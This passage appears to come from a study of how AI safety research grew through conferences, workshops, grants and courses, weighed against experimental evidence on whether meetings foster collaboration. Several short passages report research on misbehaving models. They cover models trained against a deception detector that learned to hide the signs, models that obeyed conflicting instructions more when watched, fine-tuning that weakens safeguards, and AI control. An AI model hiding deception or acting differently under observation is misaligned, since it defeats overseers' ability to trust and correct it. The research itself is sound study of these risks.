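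Elon Musk, who spoke at the conference, then gave the institute $10 million for a research programme. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". This is unusually direct evidence linking a letter to a donation. But Musk had warned publicly about AI in 2014, and CSER's (2015) announcement of the gift described him as one of its advisers. He might have funded the subject anyway, though perhaps later or through someone else.

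The institute invited applications and received nearly 300. In July it announced 37 winning teams, who would share about $7 million, an average of roughly $190,000 each. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of this because it judged that the $6 million from Musk's donation could not cover all the good proposals. It described the institute's invitation as the field's first formal request for proposals, and was pleased that the conference had "led to a decisive result".

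Open Philanthropy thought that without its own grant, the additional proposals would have been very unlikely to receive money from this competition. It thought some were fairly likely to have found funding elsewhere, but it was far from clear that most would have. Nobody seems to have established what would have happened without Musk's much larger share. Open Philanthropy's summary names seven project leaders, and four of them (Russell, Paul Christiano, Owain Evans and Heather Roff) are in the conference's group photograph. The organisers had invited people who already cared about the subject, and such people were also likely to write strong proposals.

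Running the competition quickly had drawbacks. The institute relied on volunteers working to a tight schedule, and advised finalists that requests for under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some applicants told Open Philanthropy that grants of that size hardly justified the work of applying. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Deep learning was about to dominate AI, so a slower competition might have funded more useful research.

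The links in this chain vary in strength:

| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Conference to open letter and research priorities | Documented | Conn and CSER both describe it |
| Letter to Musk's donation | Documented | Musk's stated reason, though he was already worried about AI |
| Donation to the 37 projects | Documented | Conn and Open Philanthropy |
| Conference to Open Philanthropy's grant | Partly documented | Its programme officer was in Puerto Rico, but it gave the quality of the proposals as its reason |
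| Grants to a paper on how machines can learn what people want | Documented | *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), of which Russell was a co-author, thanks the institute among several funders |
| Conference to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Inferred | Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, two of its authors, attended; Amodei, its lead author, helped to screen the grant applications |
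| Conference to OpenAI, founded in December 2015 | Inferred | Musk and Ilya Sutskever, two of its founders, attended |

The only evidence for the last two links is who was involved. The links may be real, since people can form plans over three days together, but those authors and founders worked in a small profession and had other chances to meet. Dates can also rule out a link that looks just as plausible. Three of the four people who wrote the corrigibility paper were in Puerto Rico three weeks before they published it in Austin, and the fourth, Benja Fallenstein, later won one of the grants. The paper could easily be mistaken for a product of the conference, but MIRI had announced it the previous October.

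Conn also records some smaller effects. A group of economists and business leaders, inspired by the conference and its letter, wrote their own open letter about AI and the economy. Victoria Krakovna, one of the local organisers, held two dinners in the San Francisco area where grant winners could meet other researchers. Such dinners cost very little, and if Crane is right about how ideas spread, they may have connected people as well as a formal session would, though there is no record of what came of them.

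### Asilomar and later statements

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another meeting, at Asilomar in California, which produced 23 principles for AI. The organisers gathered candidate principles from existing reports. Attendees discussed and revised these in small groups, then voted. The final list kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent of attendees supported.

Belfield reports that several thousand AI researchers signed the Asilomar principles and that over a dozen sets from other groups followed. Asilomar did not necessarily inspire these later sets, because companies and governments were also responding to public controversies, such as the one over software for predicting reoffending. Belfield also describes the Puerto Rico conference as a landmark, but he worked at CSER, so this is an insider's judgement.

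Requiring 90 per cent agreement makes a list hard to dismiss as one faction's opinion, but it also favours statements that people with different plans can all accept. The Puerto Rico document named research problems and was soon backed by funding, whereas the Asilomar principles had no budget or means of enforcement, and it is difficult to name any research that depended on them.

Later meetings have also produced statements. The Singapore Consensus, from a conference in April 2025, is closer to the Puerto Rico document because it sets out research priorities. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, usually end with a joint statement. The one from Beijing in March 2024 included a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. These joint statements are evidence that particular people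 from rival countries agreed on something, which matters for diplomacy even if it leads to no research.

### Workshops attached to large conferences

The Austin workshop followed a format that AI safety researchers have used heavily. A group of researchers proposes a one- or two-day workshop to a large conference. If the conference accepts, it provides the room and the registration desk, and thousands of potential attendees are already in town. The organisers then issue a call for papers, recruit reviewers and choose the speakers. Review is usually lighter than for the main conference, and authors can often publish the same work elsewhere later, so they can show unfinished research at little risk.

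Two regular AI safety workshops began in 2019, SafeAI at AAAI and AISafety at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Both brought AI researchers together with safety engineers from industries such as transport, and both published proceedings, which gave contributors a citable paper. The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS in 2022 was aimed more at mainstream machine-learning researchers and offered cash prizes, including some for explaining how a paper related to existential risk. The Center for AI Safety later tried to estimate the workshop's value in years of research.

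Several organisers of these workshops had attended the Puerto Rico conference. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to run the first SafeAI, and Krakovna and Steinhardt helped to organise the NeurIPS workshop. This overlap fits Crane's picture of a network held together by a few central people, though it can't show whether the conference played any part in that.

The workshop format also suits a new subfield. ICML's *Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a workshop held in Seoul on 11 July 2026 on how to align AI with people who disagree about values. Someone at ICML for an unrelated paper could drop in for an hour without first declaring an interest in safety.

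That openness makes the effects hard to trace. Proceedings and programmes list authors and speakers, but not who else attended or what they worked on the following year. Attached workshops are also fragile, because their organisers generally have to apply again each year, and a series can lapse when they lose interest or the conference committee prefers another subject.

### Invitation-only workshops

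FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety research organisation, runs the Alignment Workshops, the best-known current series of invitation-only meetings. According to its own reports, over 150 people attended the *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), over 300 attended the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) and more than 200 attended the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). Nearly 200 attended the most recent workshop, on 6 July, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

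Three of these four took place next to a big machine-learning conference, so invitation-only meetings also draw on the audience of larger events. In Seoul, a visitor could attend FAR.AI's workshop on the Monday, then the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security* (2026), and then ICML and its workshops.

*My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), a newcomer's account of the London meeting, gives a rare view of how participants were selected. It was written by a former physicist on a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. Applicants to the workshop had to describe their experience, what they hoped to achieve and whom they wanted to meet. The fellowship accepts less than 1 per cent of its applicants, and only about 15 per cent of the fellows who applied to the workshop were invited.

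The newcomer scheduled three or four private meetings a day through an app that listed everyone attending. Their fellowship project was about "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. The difficulty was telling whether the knowledge was gone or the model had merely stopped outputting it. Two people independently recommended the same researcher, who had thought about the problem for longer and criticised the project as if reviewing a paper. Another researcher shared a draft and suggested working together after the fellowship. This is one person's experience, written within weeks of the event, and the suggested collaboration may come to nothing. But it describes how a workshop could save months for someone who, like the newcomer, doesn't know whom to ask.

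The talks in Seoul illustrate another possible benefit of workshops, hearing related results on the same day. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI described penalising models during training whenever a detector inside the model found signs of deception. A stronger penalty mostly taught the models to hide the signs, although some settings produced honest work. Lu Wang of the University of Michigan reported a similar problem with tests of behaviour. Models obeyed instructions that conflicted with their values more often when they believed someone was watching, and the gap widened as the stated chance of monitoring rose. A listener who relied on one method could learn that the other was not a safe substitute. But FAR.AI put the recorded talks on YouTube, and Cundy's work was also an award-winning paper at ICML that week, so people who did not attend could learn most of this too.

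Jesse Hoogland used the Seoul workshop to launch Resolution, an organisation betting that formal theory can make automated safety research more reliable. FAR.AI's report documents the launch. Hoogland must have planned the organisation beforehand, so the workshop probably gave it publicity and potential recruits. Any hiring, funding or collaboration that resulted from the launch can so far only be inferred.

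Samuel Simko, Kellin Pelrine and Zhijing Jin all spoke at the workshop in Seoul. Nine days later, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) published conference proceedings containing a paper by these three and Punya Syon Pandey on how fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The conference had met in February, so the collaboration came before the workshop, and matching speakers to later papers would wrongly credit the workshop with it.

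### Whether invitations entrench insiders

An organiser who picks guests by reputation will tend to invite the same people again, and someone with a good idea but no prestigious fellowship may never be invited. The guests will also tend to share assumptions, and can mistake their agreement for evidence. This is a serious objection to invitation-only meetings in a field with as many unsettled questions as AI safety.

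Organisers restrict access mainly so that participants will speak candidly. The Future of Life Institute gave this reason for excluding the press from the Puerto Rico meeting, where several guests worked for competing companies. FAR.AI admits journalists but treats everything as off the record unless speakers choose otherwise, according to the Seoul event's programme page, also called *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). The London newcomer thought the selection itself made strangers more willing to talk, because everyone assumed that the others had met the same standard.

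A small meeting also gives a newcomer a better chance of meeting someone who can help. Suppose five of the people attending could do so, and the newcomer has time for eight private conversations with partners picked at random. The chance of meeting at least one of the five is about 19 per cent with 200 people present and about 2 per cent with 2,000. An app and friendly introductions improve both figures, but a small meeting keeps its advantage as long as those five people attend.

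The speakers in Seoul do not look like a closed circle. Of the 28 people FAR.AI's two pages on the event name as speakers or moderators, only Owain Evans appears in the caption of the 2015 Puerto Rico photograph. Researchers from KAIST in South Korea and Fudan University in China formed the programme committee, and the speakers' affiliations included Alibaba, the European AI Office and the open-source group EleutherAI. But speakers are only a small part of the guest list, and counting the guests who had attended an earlier workshop in the series would be a fairer test. FAR.AI's overview, *Events*, supports its claims of impact with praise from well-known guests, who are the least likely to feel shut out.

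The need for candour and a small group justifies limiting places at a workshop, but not any particular way of choosing who attends. Organisers could reserve some places for a lottery among applicants who narrowly missed an invitation, which would bring in people the usual selection process overlooks. Comparing the lottery's winners and losers over a few years would also show the effect of attending, with much less selection bias than other comparisons.

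### Conferences of the field's own

AI safety still had no conference of its own when *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* appeared in 2021. The field relied on workshops attached to other conferences and on regular invited talks at laboratories such as OpenAI.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) formed in 2024 as a nonprofit based in Paris, with Stuart Russell as president. It held its first conference in Paris on 6–7 February 2025, just before an international summit on AI there. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action that asked for binding safety standards, global cooperation and more public money for research. The second ran from 24 to 26 February 2026, and Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* (2026) reports more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. Groups can also hold workshops at the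 conference, as DFKI (2026), a German AI research centre, did to encourage collaboration between disciplines.

An independent conference can still restrict who attends. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, attendance at the first meeting was free but by invitation only. People had to submit an abstract or a statement of interest, much as FAR.AI's applicants do. Unlike FAR.AI, IASEAI has published proceedings, so outsiders can see what it accepts.

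The proceedings list 58 items and cover far more than AI safety. One paper tests whether advanced models can act stealthily, and another drafts a treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence, but others examine companies' environmental claims or predict foot complications in diabetic patients. *Mind the Gap!*, which appears in the same proceedings, called for shared venues for safety and ethics researchers. The conference could count as one, though it is less clear that the two groups read each other's papers. A specialist in alignment might find fewer useful talks there than at a narrower meeting.

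Some meetings are narrower. FAR.AI's *Events* page lists ControlConf, a two-day conference in London in March 2025 on AI control, which means limiting the harm an AI can do even if it tries to get around its safeguards. *Past Events* lists a workshop on verifying how developers build AI.

AAAI instead made alignment part of its main conference. For the 2025 meeting in Philadelphia, AAAI (2025) published the papers from a special track on AI alignment as a separate issue of 586 pages, enough for about 65 nine-page papers. The 2026 track had its own chairs and review criteria. Reviewers had to judge whether a paper dealt with a central problem of alignment and engaged with earlier work on it. Authors had to choose between this track and the main one, and papers could not be transferred between them. The stated aim was to put these questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities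 research". AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* continues the track for the February 2027 meeting.

For a doctoral student, the AAAI track may matter more than a new conference, because a paper in AAAI's proceedings counts with hiring committees that have never heard of IASEAI. A workshop paper often counts for little. The track's separate criteria also partly meet Jha and colleagues' wish for reviewers who share an author's aims. However, its topics range from superintelligence to public participation, so it still mixes several of the meanings of "alignment" that they wanted to keep apart. The 586 pages show that researchers had enough work to fill a track, but not how much of it would otherwise have appeared in the main conference or elsewhere.

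### Special interest groups and working groups

None of ACM's special interest groups is devoted to AI safety. The closest is SIGAI, its group on artificial intelligence, which dates from 1966 and was originally called SIGART. SIGAI publishes a newsletter, helps give awards and has officers for education and public policy. It also supports nine conferences, on subjects from human–robot interaction to software engineering.

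One of the nine is the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which ACM and AAAI have run since 2018. AIES covers far more than safety, but people who worked on risk could publish there before IASEAI existed. Belfield's study of activism among AI researchers appeared there in 2020.

Judging by the shared name and host, AIES probably grew out of the series that began with the 2015 Austin workshop, which Conn calls the first annual workshop on AI, ethics and society. The 2016 workshop included a mathematical model of Omohundro's drives, and two years later the conference took the workshop's name. If AIES did start this way, a small attached workshop became a permanent conference backed by two professional societies, as also happened with FAccT. The name and host don't show what SIGAI's support added, but ACM's backing can supply a publisher and administrative help, which matter most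 when volunteers get tired.

AAAI's alignment track has chairs and reviewers for only one conference at a time, so it is not a standing group. In 2008 the association set up a temporary panel on the long-term future of AI, which met at Asilomar in 2009 and was largely sceptical about an intelligence explosion. Its co-chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, were on the organising committee for the 2015 Puerto Rico conference. The panel may have helped to interest senior researchers in the subject, but this overlap is the only evidence for it.

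IASEAI is the closest thing the field has to a professional society. It holds a conference, publishes position papers on matters such as standards and research funding, does educational work and gives awards. One of the main advantages of an association is that it can survive a change of leadership, but IASEAI is only about two years old, so it is too early to judge whether it will.

Working groups with a specific task have produced clearer results. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes tests of AI systems, formed a working group on AI safety in 2023. The group released a trial benchmark in April 2024 and a full version, AILuminate, that December. AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. Members had to agree on categories of harm and how to score them, so the group also produced shared definitions. Those definitions cover ordinary misuse much better than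 the loss of control that worried participants at the Puerto Rico conference.

There is very little other evidence of what standing groups achieve for AI safety. There seems to be no published evaluation of whether SIGAI or IASEAI has drawn anyone into the field or led to research that would not have happened otherwise. ACM and AAAI could learn something about this with little effort, because they know who has submitted papers to AIES and the alignment track. They could check how many of these people had published on safety before and how many did so again.

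## Natural and field experiments on meetings and books

Experiments and natural experiments give better evidence than guest lists and dates of what would have happened without a meeting. Economists and other social scientists have used them to study several conferences and at least one programme that made books cheaper, though all of this research comes from fields other than AI safety.

### A hurricane in New Orleans

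The American Political Science Association (APSA) planned to open its annual meeting in New Orleans on 30 August 2012, but cancelled it with less than 48 hours' notice because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme was already public, so researchers could later identify the papers that had not been presented, and the cancellation was unrelated to the quality of those papers.

The cancellation allowed de Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, to estimate how a conference affects the papers presented there. They counted citations to all the papers at about the same time, so a paper from 2009 had had three more years to collect them than one from 2012. To account for this, they used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Their unaffected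 group was papers from the Midwest Political Science Association's annual meeting, a similar conference that went ahead in April 2012.

Some invented figures show how the method works. Suppose that 24 per cent of APSA papers from earlier years have a citation, but only 15 per cent of those from 2012. At the Midwest meeting, the share falls from 14 to 10 per cent. No storm hit that meeting, so its four-point fall shows how much lower the figure is simply because the papers are newer. The rest of APSA's fall is the effect of the cancellation:

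(15 − 24) − (10 − 14) = −9 − (−4) = −5 percentage points

The calculation assumes that without the storm, the two meetings' figures would have changed by the same amount. This would be wrong if, for example, APSA had attracted weaker papers than usual in 2012. This was a particular concern because 1,109 academics had signed a petition to boycott the meeting over Louisiana's refusal to recognise same-sex marriages. De Leon and McQuillin found no sign that the signatories had gone to the Midwest meeting instead, or that their publication records differed from others'. The authors at the two conferences had also changed in similar ways from year to year.

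The full data cover 29,142 papers scheduled for the two meetings between 2009 and 2012. The citation estimates use all the APSA papers but only a fifth of the Midwest ones, about 15,100 in total. Presenting a paper at a conference raised its chance of being cited at least once by about three percentage points within two years and five points within four. Only 14.5 per cent of the papers from the cancelled meeting had been cited after four years, so holding the meeting would have raised that figure by roughly 40 per cent.

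The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When de Leon and McQuillin compared papers by the same author in different years, the two-year effect rose to about eight points. When they kept only closely matched papers from the two meetings, they found a clear two-year effect only if they also compared papers by the same author. Their method probably misses some of the benefit, because authors had already prepared their talks when the meeting was cancelled, and participants could still look through the titles in the printed programmes that APSA mailed to them.

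Less prominent authors gained most, with the clearest effects for people outside the ten highest-ranked institutions and people whose earlier work had no citations. Their additional citations did not come mainly from other participants, so de Leon and McQuillin think the conference helped them improve or finish their papers. Authors with stronger records gained citations mainly from people in the same session, who had presumably learned of the paper there. APSA assigns each session a discussant to comment on the papers, and a workshop without discussants might do less to improve unfinished work.

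The cancellation seems to have most harmed papers in sessions where highly cited academics were due to both present and comment. This fits Crane's view that newcomers benefit from contact with a few central people, but most differences between session types were too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

### Finding people to work with

Campos, Leon and McQuillin used the same storm to study collaboration in *Lost in the Storm* (2018). They followed 17,467 political scientists and looked for joint papers that appeared long enough after each meeting to have started there. The cancellation reduced a participant's chance of later writing with another participant by 16 per cent. According to Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* (2017), the researchers expected 624 joint papers from the 2012 participants and found 548, a loss of 76. But Campos and colleagues counted pairs of collaborators,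 and a paper by three people who met at the conference contains three pairs, so the number of missing papers could be quite different from 76.

The lost collaborations were mostly between people at different institutions, and between people whose papers shared a broad theme. Whether two people were due to speak in the same session made no detectable difference. The pairs who did work together after the cancelled meeting published in journals ranked about five places lower, on a list of 149, than pairs from meetings that took place. Campos and colleagues also found that ordinary meetings made a person's co-authors less likely to have written with each other. They conclude that conferences help people find better-suited partners outside their usual circle.

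Gordon Research Conferences are closer in size to AI safety workshops. Each brings 80 to 150 scientists to a remote site for a week, with free afternoons and no parallel sessions. In *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, Chai and Freeman (2019) studied 15 of these conferences in biology, held between 1992 and 1995. They compared 1,254 attendees with about 2,000 biologists who had similar research topics and publication records but did not attend, and tracked both groups for five years before and after the conferences.

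Attending the conference increased collaborations with other attendees by 9.4 per cent among people who had never written with anyone else there, and by 19.5 per cent among those who had. A week together may be especially useful to people who already trust each other and have a project to continue. Chai and Freeman also found that junior attendees were 64 per cent more likely than senior ones to form collaborations with others at the conference, though junior researchers were less likely to attend.

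These figures come from a much weaker design than the storm study, because people chose to apply and organisers chose whom to accept. Before Chai and Freeman adjusted for this, attendance seemed to multiply collaborations more than tenfold among people without earlier ties. The adjustment cut the effect to 9.4 per cent, so nearly all of the apparent effect was selection. They adjusted by predicting attendance from each person's distance from the venue, career length and similarity to the typical attendee. This works only if these affect collaboration through attendance alone, and career length surely affects it in other ways. Oddly, the estimate for both groups combined was also slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the estimate for each group was positive.

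Random assignment avoids the problem of selection. Boudreau, Ganguli and colleagues (2012), in *Colocation and Scientific Collaboration*, added an experiment to a competition for $50,000 grants in medical imaging at Harvard Medical School. Anyone who wanted to apply had to attend an evening event, and 402 people did. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of 12 rooms, four on each of three evenings. Each room held 28 to 43 people, who spent 90 minutes presenting posters of their ideas and looking at other people's. Afterwards, everyone received a list of the attendees from all three evenings.

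Of the pairs who had shared a room, 0.28 per cent applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16 per cent of pairs who had been in different rooms. In the published version, *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues put the increase at 75 per cent. Rooms were assigned at random, so the difference can't come from sociable people choosing to meet each other. But joint applications were so rare that the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 112 per cent. With an average of 33 or 34 people in each room, a 75 per cent increase is about eight additional pairs across all 12 rooms.

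Sharing a room had a larger effect on people in the same clinical area, and on people who had published together before. The second result agrees with Chai and Freeman, and it is a little surprising, since previous co-authors already knew each other. Perhaps they learned from the posters that an old colleague had become interested in the same problem.

A much larger effect comes from Scialog, a series of three-day meetings where early-career scientists discuss a broad subject and then form teams to propose research. *Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) analysed four of these meetings, with 254 participants. The organisers assigned people to discussion groups of about ten and to small groups of three or four, aiming to mix disciplines and separate people who already knew each other. The assignment was therefore not random, but the organisers' scheduling software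 produced many almost equally good timetables, any of which they could have used.

Zajdela and colleagues compared one meeting's real timetable with 2,500 alternatives. They looked at pairs of participants who had not known each other beforehand and could have shared a small group under at least one of the timetables. Pairs who did share a small group at the meeting were 8.7 times as likely to write a proposal together as pairs who did not.

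This effect is probably so much larger than the one at Harvard for two reasons. In a group of four, everyone talks to everyone else, whereas in a room of 34 posters many people never speak to each other. The Scialog participants had also come to form teams, and they wrote their proposals before going home. The Harvard applicants had five weeks, and two-thirds of their applications included only one person from the event. Small assigned groups therefore seem very effective at bringing strangers together at a meeting designed to produce teams, but they might do much less at an ordinary conference.

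### Hearing about other people's work

Many papers are now free online before their authors present them, so a talk may add little for someone who could read the paper. Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas*, tested this at 25 computer science conferences held between 2013 and 2020. Attendees had used an app to mark papers that interested them and build a personal timetable. The data cover 2,481 people, 5,996 papers and almost 84,000 marks.

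The test relies on clashes in the timetable. If someone marks two talks that take place at the same time, they can attend only one, but can still read both papers. Another attendee may have marked just one of the two and be free to hear it. Teplitskiy and colleagues assumed that a person with n clashes has on average a 1/(n + 1) chance of seeing each talk. They then estimated:

chance of citing the paper = baseline + effect of the talk × 1/(n + 1)

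The baseline accounts for differences in how often papers are cited and how often people cite. Within two years, it averaged 2.4 per cent, and the talk added 1.5 percentage points. Someone with no clash therefore had a 3.9 per cent chance of citing a marked paper, compared with 3.15 per cent for someone with one clash and 2.9 per cent with two.

People also sat through talks they had not marked when these were in the same session as one they wanted to hear. Being able to attend raised the chance of citing an unmarked paper from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent. The increase is small, but there were more unmarked papers than marked ones, and Teplitskiy and colleagues estimate that papers met by accident account for 30.5 per cent of all the citations the talks produced. The estimate leaves out other chance encounters, such as hearing about a paper over coffee.

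Attendees might have cleared their timetables for the talks they cared about most, which would make a talk without clashes look more effective than it was. Teplitskiy and colleagues checked this by leaving out every case without a clash, and the estimated effects became larger. They did not know who went to which talk, so the effect of attending a talk is probably greater than they estimated.

Talks had a clear effect only on papers close to the listener's own earlier research. Teplitskiy and colleagues divided the papers into four groups by similarity to that research, and in the two most distant groups the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. This is discouraging for plans to bring separate communities together in one venue, such as the proposal in *Mind the Gap!* for AI safety and AI ethics. People from both communities might attend the same conference and still use little of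 each other's work.

Researchers can also become aware of a paper without a meeting. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) examined emails inviting researchers to review a paper for a journal. People pay less attention to such emails at weekends, which creates a roughly random difference in who notices them. Researchers who saw an invitation went on to cite the paper's main author between 0.02 and 0.03 more times a year than those who did not, or about one additional citation a year for every 35 to 47 people who saw one.

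Some of the benefit of a conference may therefore come from learning that a paper exists, which a good mailing list could provide for much less money. This is unlikely to be the whole benefit, because the political scientists in 2012 received a printed programme and still cited each other's papers less, and the computer scientists had already marked the papers whose talks they missed. Going to a talk probably makes people give some attention to work they might otherwise have saved and never read.

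### Cheaper books

The best evidence on books comes from the Second World War, when the US government took control of German-owned copyrights and licensed American publishers to reprint German science books, often at much lower prices. Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser studied this policy, the Book Republication Program, in *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (2018). They again used difference-in-differences, comparing the German books with Swiss science books, which were unaffected because Switzerland was neutral and its publishers kept their copyrights.

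Citations to the reprinted German books rose strongly compared with citations to the Swiss ones. Each 10 per cent reduction in a book's price was associated with a 43 per cent increase in citations. Biasi and Moser traced copies of the books to libraries across the United States. The cheaper books reached less wealthy institutions, and citations rose most in places whose libraries had acquired them. New doctorates and patents that drew on the books' subject matter also increased.

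The link between the books and the citations is convincing because it appears both across books and across places. The 43 per cent figure needs more caution because publishers decided what to reprint and how much to charge, and they may have cut prices most for books they expected to sell well. The war had also increased American demand for some kinds of science.

The reprinted books contained established knowledge that was hard to get in the United States. But most of the papers in Müller's expensive volume on AI risk were already available elsewhere, and the two dedicated AI safety textbooks are already free. The wartime result supports making those textbooks free, particularly for students at poorer universities. It doesn't measure how many more people would learn the subject if someone wrote a new textbook.

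### More research or different partners

Most of these studies measured the spread of ideas or the formation of partnerships, which is only part of what "speeding up" a field can mean. Where they also looked at total output or success, they generally found no detectable change:

| Study | What increased | What did not detectably change |
|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues | Writing with another participant | Published papers per author |
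| Chai and Freeman | Collaborations between attendees, in each of the two groups | Attendees' collaborations with anyone |
| Zajdela and colleagues | Joint proposals by people who had shared a small group | A proposal's chance of getting funded |

The political scientists who missed their conference seem to have found other people to write with. Campos and colleagues estimate that the cancellation reduced each person's output by about 0.01 published papers, which is well within the margin of error. Alternatively, one missed meeting may have too small an effect on a person's output to measure. But anyone who treats every joint paper that began at a workshop as additional research will overestimate what the workshop achieved.

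*Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) adds to this doubt. Researchers with many collaborators publish more, but the study suggests this is partly because productive people attract collaborators. If so, helping people collaborate might not make them more productive. The study was not an experiment, and it recommends natural experiments as a more decisive test.

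Two other studies that de Leon and McQuillin discuss point to effects on output. In one, Francine Blau and colleagues followed a mentoring workshop for female assistant professors, where small groups discussed each participant's unfinished paper. The organisers chose among applicants at random, and participants went on to publish more and win more grants than the applicants who were not chosen. This is good evidence for intensive mentoring, but few conferences offer anything like it.

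Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied the First World War and the years after it, when many scientists could not attend international meetings and received foreign journals late. These scientists became less productive, which suggests that researchers need to know what others are doing. But the two disruptions happened together, so nobody can tell how much harm each did.

The evidence on the spread of ideas is stronger, and it shows that talks do more than lead people to a paper sooner. If that were their only effect, those who missed a talk would gradually catch up. Instead, in the data from Teplitskiy and colleagues, the gap grew from 1.3 percentage points after one year to 2.4 after five, and it was still about that size after seven. The gap in political science also widened between the second and fourth years. Many of those who missed a presentation seem never to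 have used the work.

However, citations are a poor measure of progress. A researcher may cite a paper in passing, or to disagree with it. Of the conference studies, Campos and colleagues' comes closest to measuring quality, with its result on lower-ranked journals, but where a paper is published reflects the judgement of editors in an established discipline. None of the studies examined whether a meeting led anyone to solve an important problem earlier.

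### Would a small new field respond in the same way?

APSA's meeting draws people from more than 700 institutions, most of whom have never met. AI safety has far fewer researchers, and many of them already know each other from earlier workshops, shared offices or online forums. If meetings work mainly by introducing strangers, they should have less effect in AI safety.

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether meetings help strangers or existing collaborators more. Campos and colleagues found that the storm mainly prevented new partnerships, and the large effect at Scialog was among strangers. But at the Gordon conferences and at Harvard, people who had already written together benefited more than others. These results can all be true if meetings give newcomers introductions and give established researchers a reason to return to a shared project. A small field could then still benefit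 from meetings after everyone has met, though renewing old partnerships would not give anyone new collaborators.

The most consistent finding, seen in both political science and biology, is that junior or little-known people gained more than established ones. Invitation-only workshops that choose people by reputation may therefore exclude the people who would benefit most.

In several of the studies, the measured effects also depended on how similar the participants' research was, so a narrow meeting, such as one on AI control, is more likely to produce them than a broad conference on safe and ethical AI. An organiser who wants to connect distant groups might do better to put people from different disciplines in the same small groups, as Scialog did, than to rely on talks.

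A meeting can add less when researchers already have other ways of keeping in touch. *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration* (2025) found that easier travel increased joint research between Chinese and foreign scholars less when they were already writing more conference papers together. Conferences and visits seem to be partial substitutes, though the measure is imperfect because a joint conference paper is itself a collaboration. If the same holds in AI safety, another workshop will do little for a researcher in London or San Francisco who meets colleagues every week, but considerably more for someone working alone in a city without a safety group.

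The largest gap in the evidence concerns a field's first meetings. The hurricane stopped one conference in a long annual series, in a discipline with many others, and most authors could present their work elsewhere. A founding meeting such as the one in Puerto Rico in 2015 may matter far more, because nothing else can replace it, or less than it seems, if the people involved were about to organise themselves anyway. No experiment has tested this, and one would be hard to design because researchers can't cancel founding meetings at random.

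The results don't reliably predict how many partnerships even an ordinary workshop will produce. At Harvard, sharing a room added 0.12 percentage points to a pair's chance of applying together. A workshop of 200 people contains 19,900 possible pairs, so the same increase for every pair would produce about 24 additional partnerships. But people don't talk to all 199 other participants in two days. If each person talks privately with eight others, only 800 pairs talk, and the same increase for those pairs would produce about one additional partnership.

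AI safety organisers could learn more by running their own experiment. Randomly dividing those 200 people into groups of four for one session would put 300 pairs together. If the effect were as large as at Scialog, about 39 of those pairs would later write a proposal together, compared with about five of 300 pairs who had not shared a group. One workshop would be enough to detect that difference. If the effect were only as large as at Harvard, the organisers would expect fewer than one joint proposal from the 300 pairs, with or without the session, and would have to combine results from dozens of workshops to learn anything.

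## Follow-up surveys and cost-effectiveness estimates

Organisers of AI safety programmes don't seem to have published any randomised trials of them. They follow up former participants by looking up their careers or asking what difference the programme made. The Center for AI Safety has also used guesses about this difference to estimate years of research per dollar. All these results depend on what participants would have done without the programme, which nobody has measured.

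### BlueDot Impact's 2022 course

The most complete published follow-up of an introductory course covers the 2022 alignment version of AI Safety Fundamentals, which used Ngo's reading list. The course had 450 applicants, offered places to 342 of them and cost about £440 per student. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, published in June 2024, 18 of the 342 were working on AI safety when they received their offers, and 123 were working on it more or less full-time about two years later.

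BlueDot took the first number from application forms and the second from online profiles and an alumni survey in January 2024. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already told BlueDot that they wanted to work on AI safety. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career. BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course, but its conclusion counts all 20. On that figure, the course cost about £7,500 for each additional person, compared with £1,400 if it gets credit for all 105.

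BlueDot gives no response rate for the survey and has no comparison group, although it rejected 108 applicants whose careers it could have looked up in the same way. If 10 per cent of them were working on AI safety by 2024, the same rate among the 342 would give 34 people, and the course would have added about 89. A rate of 25 per cent would mean the course added about 37, and a rate of 36 per cent would mean it added nobody. High rates are possible because ChatGPT drew many people to the subject after its release in late 2022. The rejected applicants were probably less promising on average, so this comparison would slightly overstate the course's effect.

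The figure of 20 could also be too low, since some of the 85 might have given up without the course. BlueDot did not reliably know who attended the sessions or did the reading in 2022, so some of the 123 may have hardly taken part.

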